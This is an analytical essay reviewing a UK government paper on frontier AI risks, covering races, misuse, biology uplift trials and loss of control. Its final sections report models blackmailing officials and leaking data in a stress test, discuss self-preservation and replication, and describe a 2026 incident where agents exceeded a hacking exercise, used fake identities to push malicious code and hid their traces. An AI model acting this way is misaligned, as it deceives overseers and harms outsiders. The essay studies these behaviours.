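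Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers everywhere use it, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. This dispute is mostly about money and national advantage, whereas the concern in the UK paper was that a model's abilities could be copied without its safeguards. Both concerns arise because an API that is useful to customers is also useful to someone training a copy.

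#### Theft

A thief who takes the weights has the whole model, and can modify it and run it in private. The paper says frontier developers would need to invest much more in security to withstand the best-resourced attackers, in practice the intelligence services of large states. It cites only one source for this, which was unpublished at the time.

Christiano went much further in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China might steal a very powerful system partway through its development, and the American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. On this view, poor security also makes races worse, a connection that the UK paper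 did not draw.

### Missing safety standards

The UK government compared AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology on which much of the economy depends. Such industries often have their own regulators, technical codes and certification. Some researchers wanted AI developers to learn from aviation, healthcare and nuclear engineering. In 2023 international standards bodies were still developing AI standards, and governments had little capacity to check models themselves. Oversight was also harder because companies often develop a system in one country and deploy it in another.

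As a stopgap, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offered the few companies at the cutting edge a "potential menu" of practices, from which they could adopt whichever they judged appropriate. The position is similar three years later. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* acknowledged that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. The institute proposed to help develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it did not want to mandate requirements.

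Outside checking still depends on the AI companies' consent, whereas aircraft manufacturers cannot opt out of certification. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to the two companies' newest models, although by December AISI was again publishing results from pre-release testing.

Missing standards are an odd item in a list of causes, because a standard is a remedy. Their absence also results partly from the difficulty of evaluating AI systems. An aviation regulator can require a wing to bear a given load because engineers know how to measure the load and what happens when it is too great. Nobody can yet write an equivalent rule for misalignment. The difficulty of evaluation does not explain the lack of standards for securing model weights or reporting incidents.

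### Weak incentives and races

The UK government argued that AI developers have too little reason to prevent harm, because society as a whole would bear many of the harms from an unsafe system. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. A company that emits carbon, for example, suffers only a small part of the damage, so it has too little reason to stop. The government added that competition could produce a "race to the bottom", in which developers hurry and spend too little on safety. If only one developer committed to strict standards, it might fall behind.

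The table below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or fast. Each cell gives their profits and the loss to everyone else.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3, others lose 0 | A gets 1, B gets 4, others lose 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1, others lose 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2, others lose 8 |

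If B is careful, A earns 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both end up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had been careful. The developers in this race would themselves welcome a way out of it, such as an enforceable agreement.

The externality is a separate problem from the race, though the paper combines them. If the bottom right-hand cell gave each developer 4 when both are fast, they would like the outcome and have no reason to want an agreement, but everyone else would still lose 8. Only outside pressure would then help, such as a law making developers pay for some of the damage. In the original table, any penalty above 1 for being fast would make caution the better choice. Voluntary commitments can help in the original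 game but are close to useless in the changed one, so it matters which one the companies are really playing.

The drafters' evidence was thin. They cited news stories about Microsoft and Google rushing to release chatbots in early 2023, and theoretical models of development races. The stories show that companies were in a hurry, and the models depend on their assumptions, but neither measures how much safety work anyone skipped. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in the notes, is a better sign that the worry was real. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level general AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead.

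Developers have since described the same dilemma. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, compares two ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable. A developer can hold its models to a fixed standard, which might put it at a disadvantage if others are less strict. Or it can assess how much risk its model adds to what is already available, but then each release makes the next one easier to justify, and total risk rises through "risk creep". The forum left open which approach developers should use.

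AISI and FAR.AI both found large differences between leading companies' safeguards against misuse, and some companies had spent heavily on defences that their competitors did without. This contradicts the simplest version of the race argument, which predicts that every developer sinks to the level of the least careful one. Customers, reputation or the beliefs of staff evidently have some influence. But the same results show that a company can neglect its safeguards and remain among the leaders, which is most of what the government was worried about.

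### Market concentration

Training a frontier model costs so much up front that small companies struggle to enter the market. The UK government thought established leaders also had better access to computing power and skilled staff. It thought an early lead might grow, because the leader could train on its users' data or use its own AI to speed up research. A note quotes Anthropic telling investors in a pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

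That has not come true so far, at least for capability. In AISI's comparisons, open models trail the leading models by only months, and distillation probably helps them keep up. But a model that is nearly as good does not automatically win customers, so the market can be concentrated even when the gap in capability is narrow.

The government said concentration "might exacerbate various risks" and then listed its effects as less innovation, less consumer choice, less say over personal data, possible manipulation and surveillance, and an erosion of democratic norms. None of these requires an attacker or a malfunction. Concentration therefore looks more like a harm than a risk factor by the glossary's definition, and would have fitted under societal harms next to job disruption.

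Market concentration could increase or reduce the other dangers. According to a note, some people fear that a few dominant companies would not compete on safety and would gain too much influence over their regulators. But with fewer developers, fewer companies would be racing each other. A single owner of both companies in the table would choose caution, because that gives a total of 6 rather than 4. Governments would also find it easier to inspect three companies than thirty.

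### Which factors feed which risks

The paper later links some of the factors to particular risks. For example, it describes bias as a kind of alignment problem, and competition as a reason for handing decisions to AI systems. The other links in the table are inferences.

| Factor | Societal harms | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe design | Bias nobody intended | Jailbreaks | Unintended goals |
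| Poor evaluation | Sources of bias are hard to find | Dangerous skills go unnoticed | Misalignment goes unnoticed |
| Untracked use | Malfunctions go unreported | Attackers work in private | Nobody can recall a stolen or copied system |
| Missing standards | No agreed test before use in hiring or medicine | No minimum level of safeguards | No agreed point at which to stop |
| Weak incentives | The public bears the cost | Too little spending on safeguards | Pressure to hand over decisions |
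| Market concentration | Direct harm to choice and privacy | Unclear | Unclear |

The design and evaluation factors best fit the label "cross-cutting", since they contribute directly to all three risks and the evidence for those links is good. Untracked use matters mainly for misuse. Missing standards and weak incentives contribute to the risks largely through the other factors. For example, a developer in a hurry tests less and protects its model weights less well.

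Because the factors affect one another, a government cannot always reduce one without increasing another. Open release spreads power among more companies but makes misuse harder to trace. Strict security requirements would protect model weights but cost small developers proportionally more. The paper acknowledged one such conflict in a later passage, warning that a watermarking system for AI-generated content run with the major companies could concentrate power further. In Annex A, GO-Science avoided part of this difficulty by treating access, ownership and safety measures as uncertainties that would shape both "risk and opportunity". That approach suits open release and market concentration better than a list of factors that only increase risk.

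## How the paper separated societal harms from misuse

The UK government gave no rule for separating societal harms from misuse, but its discussion paper evidently sorts them by intent. Misuse requires someone who wants to cause harm and uses an AI system to do it, whereas societal harms come about without anyone wanting them, though many follow from deliberate decisions. An employer who replaces staff with AI does so on purpose, but usually to save money, so the lost jobs are a societal harm.

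### False information under both headings

The paper covers false information under both societal harms and misuse, and separates the cases by intent. The societal harms section describes a degraded "information environment", which includes false statements that chatbots produce and users repeat in good faith. The misuse section covers people who use AI to spread falsehoods deliberately. The glossary makes the same distinction, defining misinformation as incorrect or misleading information spread "without harmful intent" and disinformation as deliberately false information spread to deceive.

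The rule is easy to apply in simple cases. Nobody has lied when a user tells a friend a false medical claim that a chatbot invented, but a propaganda agency that orders a thousand fake eyewitness accounts is lying. The rule works less well when readers believe false information and share it, as many must for a propaganda campaign to succeed. These readers have no harmful intent, so by the glossary's definitions the same text is disinformation when the agency posts it and misinformation when a reader does.

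The paper did not consistently separate societal harms from deliberate misuse. Among the harms of a degraded information environment, it listed political division through "malicious and non-malicious mechanisms". As evidence that courts would be affected early, it cited a news story about Tesla's lawyers, who had argued that statements by Elon Musk could be deepfakes. The lawyers made this argument deliberately, to win a case, and they did not need to use AI because the argument depended only on the court knowing that deepfakes exist.

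It is still useful to separate harms by intent, because intent affects which remedies work. A developer can train a model to refuse a propagandist's requests or close the propagandist's account, but neither helps an honest user whom the model has misinformed. That user needs a more accurate model or a habit of checking its answers. Watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, might help in both cases. The paper discusses it under both headings but describes it as unreliable for now, partly because users may be able to evade detection.

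### The three societal harms

#### The information environment

The paper first argues that frontier AI makes realistic content cheap to produce, so people come across more false portrayals of people and events. Some believe them and make bad decisions. Others tire of sorting true from false and ignore all of it, including verified information. Models also add falsehoods by hallucinating, or confidently stating things they have invented. Search engines that answer questions with AI may also send fewer readers to news sites, leaving those sites less money for debunking falsehoods.

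Much of the evidence concerned people's habits rather than AI. In 2022, the media regulator Ofcom reported that 30% of UK adults who go online were unsure whether information was true or did not consider the question. This describes habits from before most people had used a chatbot. It suggests that a large minority would be vulnerable to more false content, but it does not show how much of that content AI would produce or how many people would see it. The paper also stated that adults and children overestimate their ability to spot misinformation. For this it cited a qualitative Ofcom study, which can explain how people misjudge themselves but cannot measure how many do.

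The paper gave less evidence about chatbots themselves. It said that AI had invented dangerous information, radicalised people and nudged users towards harmful actions, but its only support for these claims was a news story about a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. It acknowledged that many of the harms were not new and that AI might mainly speed up existing trends. It also cited an experiment in which AI assistants improved conversations about divisive topics.

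In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that people were increasingly using AI to research political issues, and that over a third of UK citizens had used it for emotional support or social interaction. These uses aren't harmful in themselves, but a mistake or slant in one popular model can now reach millions of people who asked for its advice, and they are likely to take it more seriously than a social media post they scrolled past.

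#### Labour markets

The passage on jobs is less alarming. New technology takes over some tasks and creates others, which disrupts workers as they move between them. The paper called this disruption "temporary" in many cases and noted that 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940. It added that the economy might return to the pattern before 1980, when new roles roughly made up for those lost to automation. This was meant to reassure, but it implies that new roles have not kept up since 1980.

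The paper listed IT, finance and law as the industries AI would affect most, and education, manufacturing, agriculture and mining as the least exposed. It said "studies suggest" this, but the note cites only one source, a Goldman Sachs report. Including education among the least exposed is also odd, because the paper had just described teaching as an area where AI could greatly reduce administrative work.

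Exposure measures how much of an industry's work AI could do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Suppose AI halves the hours needed to write a program. A software firm would then need half as many programmers for the same orders, but if cheaper software led customers to order twice as much, it would need as many as before.

The forecast for IT has come true for tasks, since AI agents now write most of the code at leading AI companies. But a company can respond by hiring fewer programmers, or by taking on more projects and hiring people to direct the agents, and the government's framework gives no way to predict which.

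#### Bias

Bias gets into a model mainly through its training data. Books and websites contain stereotypes and derogatory language and over-represent cultures with good internet access, and a model that learns to predict such text learns these patterns too. Deleting attributes such as race and gender from the data generally does not solve the problem, according to the paper. A model that screens job applications can still infer an applicant's ethnicity from a name or an address, and can then reproduce the prejudices in past hiring decisions.

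Two features of frontier AI could make the problem of bias worse. Because developers cannot trace how a model reaches a decision, a rejected applicant is unlikely to find out whether race or gender played a part. And as AI-generated text fills more of the internet, later models may train on the biased output of earlier ones. The paper said developers could reduce bias by choosing training data carefully and checking a model's outputs. It also warned that some differences in treatment are legitimate, such as a doctor varying a dose with age, so developers cannot simply remove every difference between groups.

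At the end of this passage, the UK government called discrimination by a model "a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The paper's categories therefore overlap, since misalignment is also the government's main reason for fearing a loss of control. For example, the paper lists biased healthcare decisions under societal harms, but it lists medical algorithms that misdiagnose American patients under loss of control, as misaligned systems that organisations already use.

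The comparison between bias and misalignment is only partly right. A developer who asks for a chatbot that treats people equally and gets one that does not has an alignment problem. But if a developer trains a model to imitate a company's past hiring decisions, and those decisions were unfair, the model will be biased even when it does exactly what the developer intended. It counts as misaligned only if it is judged by what is fair to the applicants. The paper's glossary allows for this by defining alignment in terms of human values as well as intentions. The classification mattered later, when AISI dropped bias from its remit but kept studying whether models could evade human control.

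### Three kinds of misuse

The paper covered three kinds of misuse: dual-use science (research that can help either medicine or weapons), cyber-attacks and disinformation. For the first two, it described what AI could do at the time, then what it might do later, then the likely effects. For disinformation, it combined these parts and mixed forecasts with things that had already happened.

| | Ability in 2023 | Expected ability | Effects |
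|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tailored scientific knowledge and some help with designing experiments | Better planning, clearer instructions and more automation | Limited so far, with potential to grow |
| Cyber-attacks | Advice for beginners, time saved for experts, more convincing scams | Faster and larger attacks, possibly without human involvement | More harm to services and individuals, with an uncertain balance between attack and defence |
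| Disinformation | Cheap, realistic text and deepfakes | Messages tailored to each reader, from systems that learn what works | Confusion, loss of trust and a greater chance of high-impact events |

The pattern is useful because it separates claims that readers could check in 2023 from forecasts. It is less useful for inferring effects from abilities, since an attack also needs money, materials and willing people. The paper also applied its column on existing abilities loosely. For the statement that AI systems "create new attack techniques", it cited a conference presentation from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. AISI has since commissioned better evidence on how AI helps less skilled hackers, from a randomised trial with 157 participants described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

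Sorting by intent is also difficult in practice for dual-use science. A developer can see what a user asks but not why, and a legitimate researcher may ask the same question as someone planning an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked the conversations voluntarily, with no legal guardrails against such use. Anthropic had to act before anyone could establish the scientists' intent, even if it might be clear to a court afterwards.

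### Propaganda and persuasion

The drafters gave several reasons to expect AI to improve disinformation, and cost is the weakest. They argued that cheap AI-written content would let more people run campaigns, but acknowledged that human-written disinformation was already cheap, citing *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?* for both points. If money was not a major obstacle, lowering the cost would not enable many more campaigns.

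The argument from realism had better support. In experiments with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, people could tell its text from human writing only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with text from smaller models. But text that passes as human isn't necessarily persuasive, since much of the propaganda that people write persuades nobody.

The paper's most relevant study on persuasion appears under loss of control. About 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion, and in a later survey they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. The AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had become more persuasive, as the paper had predicted.

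Participants in an experiment of this kind pay attention because a researcher asked them to. A propagandist has to win attention first, and the paper's point about saturation applies here too, since people who ignore most of what they see online will ignore most propaganda. Chatbots have an advantage over mass posting because users start the conversation and often stay for a while. The greater danger may therefore come from assistants that people already trust, especially now that many use them for political questions.

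Persuasion by a trusted assistant is hard to place under one heading because three different causes could give the user similar answers. If the assistant favoured one party because its training data did, that would be a societal harm. If its owner had ordered the slant, that would be misuse. If the system had its own goals and was trying to gain influence, that would be loss of control.

### Whether AI helps more than a web search

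Since 2023, researchers have made many of the comparisons between AI help and web search that the drafters found missing in biology. They call the difference "uplift", the extra ability a person gets from AI beyond what existing tools provide. They usually assign people at random to work with the internet alone or with AI as well, then compare the results.

#### Planning and computer work

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published one of the first comparisons of biological attack planning with and without a language model, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Fifteen teams planned an attack, some using only the internet and some also using a language model, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap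 at least that large would turn up about 64% of the time even if the models made no difference. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have stood out. But the models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result gave some support to the UK government's view that the impact of existing systems was limited.

Later trials of computer-based work found large effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat internet-only experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90%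 of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute found something similar when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for work with viruses. With AI, their odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success itself rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, or 2.7 times the share. The institute concluded that some of the barriers that had limited risky research to trained specialists were eroding.

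Gupta and colleagues' own study, for Amazon, had more mixed results. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and had them plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some used the model only to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. The researchers found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and the least uplift for biological ones. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

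"No material uplift" is a weaker claim than "no uplift" because the researchers set a demanding threshold. For both new and revised plans, AI had to raise a score by at least 10% of the scale, and the increase had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

#### Work in a real laboratory

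*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work, rather than just plan it. Earlier studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. This one gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous subjects.

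Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in all, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though no effect was still plausible. People with AI did get further, reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than people without it. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

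The result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and had a researcher on the trial. The researcher cautioned that such trials may underestimate AI because participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, about 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. The trial cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

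Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' conversations and notebooks that many people with AI had used the wrong materials for one task, often on a model's advice. This offers another explanation for a result that many readers took to mean that a chatbot cannot replace practical skill. The task began with a choice of materials, which a person can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, 12 of whom succeeded, which seemed to show that practical skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and only 29 went on to use the right materials and method. The success rate for the practical work could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures implied.

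According to Rodriguez and colleagues, newer models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Repeating the trial with current models would therefore probably show more uplift. How much more is uncertain, since even at 41%, most people fail at the practical stage.

#### Experts, and a changing baseline

Most of these studies tested novices, who are the furthest from being dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates made better plans with the model than with the internet alone, although the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial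 of experts doing practical laboratory work, which would give better evidence about the most capable attackers.

Uplift also has no fixed relation to danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They presumably thought that much of the risk comes from people who don't need such help, or that AI would leave other obstacles in place. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a useful warning against treating a fivefold uplift as a fivefold increase in risk.

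Some developers have stopped using web search as the comparison. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection tested whether it helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available, did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its results as not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense for deciding whether one more release adds danger, but it is vulnerable to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described.

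### What the drafters left out

The UK government acknowledged that the paper was not comprehensive. The paper covered "only a few" societal harms and "only a few important misuse risks", and stated in both cases that this was not meant to downplay the others. The only omission it named was powerful narrow systems.

The paper has no passage on global inequality, although it was a topic for the summit's roundtable on AI in society. The paper also does not discuss copyright in training data or AI's energy use. It mentions other subjects only in passing, under headings where a reader might not look for them, such as surveillance under market concentration and sextortion under cyber-attacks.

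## What the paper said about loss of control

People lose control of AI systems when they can no longer direct or correct them. In the discussion paper, the UK government described two ways this might happen. People might gradually hand over important decisions until they found it hard to take any back, or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, the international report that Yoshua Bengio chaired after the summit calls these passive and active loss of control. The government expected that systems would gain influence more easily once people had already handed over a lot of control. For example, a system that already runs a company's finances would need to take fewer steps to work against the company.

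### Handing over decisions

In the passive argument, organisations adopt AI systems that are cheaper than people or work at least as well. As the systems improve, holding back becomes a greater disadvantage, because a firm that has a person check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Production then comes to depend on the systems, which may change the processes they are part of in ways people struggle to follow. The paper said this was already happening in finance. By that stage, removing the systems is expensive and perhaps dangerous, and society may be moving in a direction that no developer intended. The paper compared this with climate change, which has been hard to stop even though many people can see it happening.

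The paper cited two essays for this outcome. One of them, *What Failure Looks Like*, is by Paul Christiano, who also reviewed the paper. The idea was common in 2023. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed competition that pushes people to "cede control to AIs" as one of four main sources of catastrophe.

The drafters also expected people to trust AI too much, and named three reasons. Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer over one's own judgement, confirmation bias means favouring information that fits what one already believes, and anthropomorphism means treating a machine as if it were a person. Their evidence was mixed. One of the two studies they cited for automation bias found that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. That preference is a mistake only when the algorithm is worse. For confirmation bias, they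 cited Anthropic's finding that language models repeat users' political views back to them. This would reinforce the bias in people who have it, but the finding doesn't show that people have it.

#### Were those systems misaligned?

The paper said that organisations were "already deploying misaligned AI systems", meaning systems that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. It cited recommendation algorithms and medical software, though neither is a very good example.

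A medical program that misdiagnoses a patient usually has the right goal but is bad at reaching it. The paper's sources are complaints about products that did not work, as their titles suggest. The paper cites *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* for the general claim, and for misdiagnosis it cites an article on how IBM's Watson "overpromised and underdelivered" in health care.

Recommendation algorithms more closely resemble the specification problem. A company trains a program to keep people watching, and the program may recommend extremist videos because they keep some people watching, even though viewing time is only a proxy for what people want. But if the company mainly wants viewing time, the program is misaligned with its users or with society and arguably not with its developer.

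Developers can usually reduce incompetence by building better systems, but a system with the wrong goal may do more damage as it becomes more capable. Old diagnostic errors are therefore poor evidence that advanced AI will have unintended goals.

The label matters less for the passive argument, since depending on a system that is often wrong is bad whatever the cause. But the paper acknowledged that organisations hand over control partly because AI often does as well as people or better, and in those cases handing over may be the right decision. Many sensible decisions add up to a loss of control only if people could not reverse them when something went wrong. The paper gave reasons to think reversal would become hard, but little evidence of how hard.

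### When a system acts against human control

The paper set two requirements for active loss of control. A system must be disposed to take actions that reduce human control, and it must have the capabilities to succeed "in the face of countermeasures". Both are necessary because people can stop a system that lacks the capabilities, and a system that lacks the disposition has no reason to use its capabilities in this way.

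#### Disposition

Someone could deliberately give a system this disposition, for example by giving it the objective of preserving itself. The paper suggested that terrorists might do this to cause harm or gain attention, and noted that some people regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. Safeguards might not help, because a bad actor could remove them. A note adds that where safeguards limit what a system can do, people who remove them may have more capable systems than responsible users do.

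Deliberately giving an AI system dangerous goals is misuse, because the paper separates misuse from its other headings by intent. But including it under loss of control strengthens the argument, which then needs no theory about what goals an AI system would develop by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that some highly capable system develops dangerous goals by accident and a 50% chance that somebody deliberately gives such a system dangerous goals. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 55%. A sceptic who cuts the 10% to zero only lowers the total to 50%, and has to argue about capability or countermeasures instead.

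The argument about accidental goals is more disputed. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers have no reliable way to give an advanced system the goals they intend, or to check which goals it has.
2. Many of the goals it might have instead would be easier to achieve with less human control.
3. An advanced system may consistently take actions that advance its goals.
4. Such a system might therefore act to reduce human control without anyone telling it to.

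The paper supported the first step with laboratory examples, including OpenAI's simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Two of the studies it cited were about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. In one of these, Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran skilfully past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which during training had also meant getting the coin.

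The paper's glossary muddles this by defining misgeneralisation as performing badly in a new context. Its example is a program trained on white cats that labels a black cat a dog, which is simply a mistake. Goal misgeneralisation is relevant to loss of control because the program, like the one in the video game, is still good at something.

For the second step, the paper cited a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The reasoning is that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any purpose. A system told to maximise a company's sales can't sell anything once it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal even if it has no attachment to its own existence. A system that answers one question and stops has almost nothing to gain from influence, while one that works for months on an open-ended goal has a lot to gain. The paper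 did not make this distinction here, though it noted elsewhere that leading companies were trying to build agents of the second kind.

The third step, that a system would act consistently across settings, was the weakest in 2023. A system can behave badly in one setting without having a stable goal that it pursues in others, and the agents of the time lost track of simple tasks, let alone long plans. The paper said only that future systems "may" act consistently.

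#### Capability, and the early signs of it

The paper said that existing systems could not pose a significant risk of loss of control, but it listed three abilities that had begun to appear. It said any early danger would probably come from AI manipulating people or exploiting software flaws, because AI was almost entirely confined to computers.

The paper gave examples of manipulation. Users of a companion chatbot based on GPT-3 quickly came to trust it, and one described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". Language models tended to agree with a user's stated views, and larger models did so more. In simple games of deception, models could keep up a coherent lie, and larger models lied more persuasively.

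The paper's last example was *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), a study that asked people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The paper said that 1,500 participants used an opinionated model, but the whole experiment had 1,506 participants, and only the treatment group used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The shift in that group's opinions is decent evidence that a model can influence people, but it isn't evidence about whether a model would try to, because the researchers chose the opinion.

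According to a note in the paper, an AI system that could manipulate people as romance scammers do would have a source of money. Nearly 70,000 people reported such scams to American authorities in 2022, with losses of more than $1 billion, or over $14,000 each on average.

The second ability was cyber offence, which could give a system money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure. The third was autonomous replication and adaptation. A system with this ability could keep itself running, copy itself to other computers and adapt when people tried to remove it. Switching off one copy would achieve little. The drafters stated that no system could do this, although agents could manage some of the relevant tasks. They cited the ARC Evals test, in which agents built on GPT-4 and Claude struggled with ordinary websites. Testing the smaller tasks involved in replication lets testers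 see progress before a system can replicate. But success on these tasks is an imperfect guide to whether an agent could replicate, because it would have to complete them all in sequence while people may be trying to stop it.

### The sceptics and the reply

The paper reported that some experts thought highly capable general-purpose agents might never exist, and that others thought such agents would be easy to control. Some doubted that anyone could judge the plausibility of such hypothetical futures, or thought that discussing them drew attention away from present harms. The paper added that even a very capable system would need to be given, or to gain, control over something important, such as military or financial systems, before it could cause a catastrophe. It called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". GO-Science likewise wrote in Annex A that many experts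 considered an existential threat highly unlikely, although it could not rule one out.

Sceptics get much less space in the notes than in the text. The only sceptical work cited in this part of the paper is a magazine article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, *AI Causes Real Harm*. It is cited twice and is the sole source for the statement that "many experts" think the likelihood is very low. For the opposing view, the paper cites Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Bostrom and a handful of technical papers. It also cites the 2023 statement on extinction, signed by the heads of three leading AI companies and more than 100 professors, as evidence that many experts feared losing control. That statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not mention control, so a signatory might have been thinking of engineered viruses.

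The paper replied that the risks needed research "regardless of likelihood", since they could do great harm and make one another worse. This answers people who think the danger is improbable, but not those who think nobody can usefully study it or that the research takes money and attention from more urgent problems. A better reply to them is that much of this research, such as finding out why a model ignores its limits or why staff accept its mistakes, is also useful to people who worry only about present harms.

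### Disposition in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 the evidence of unintended goals came from toy problems, but by 2025 researchers could test agents on tasks resembling office work. The House of Lords Library described a study in which models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The company was fictional and the researchers deliberately put the models under stress, so the study showed that models could behave this way, but not how often they would.

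In the summer of 2026 agents began acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the hacking exercise that led the institute to pause its riskiest tests. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code past the maintainer of a public software project. It used several fake identities and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

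Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the agent used deception to complete its task, and called this the kind of goal-directed deception that had until recently been "largely theoretical". The behaviour resembles the paper's second and third steps on a small scale, because avoiding human scrutiny was useful for solving a hacking puzzle and the agent kept doing it.

This evidence warrants caution. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the puzzle appear unsolvable within the rules, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. The rate of misbehaviour also varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of 43 runs (21%) for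 Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent might also have thought that everything it met was part of the exercise, in which case it would not have been dishonest. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for AISI by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. These results make an honest mistake a less convincing explanation, although a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what drives its behaviour during a task.

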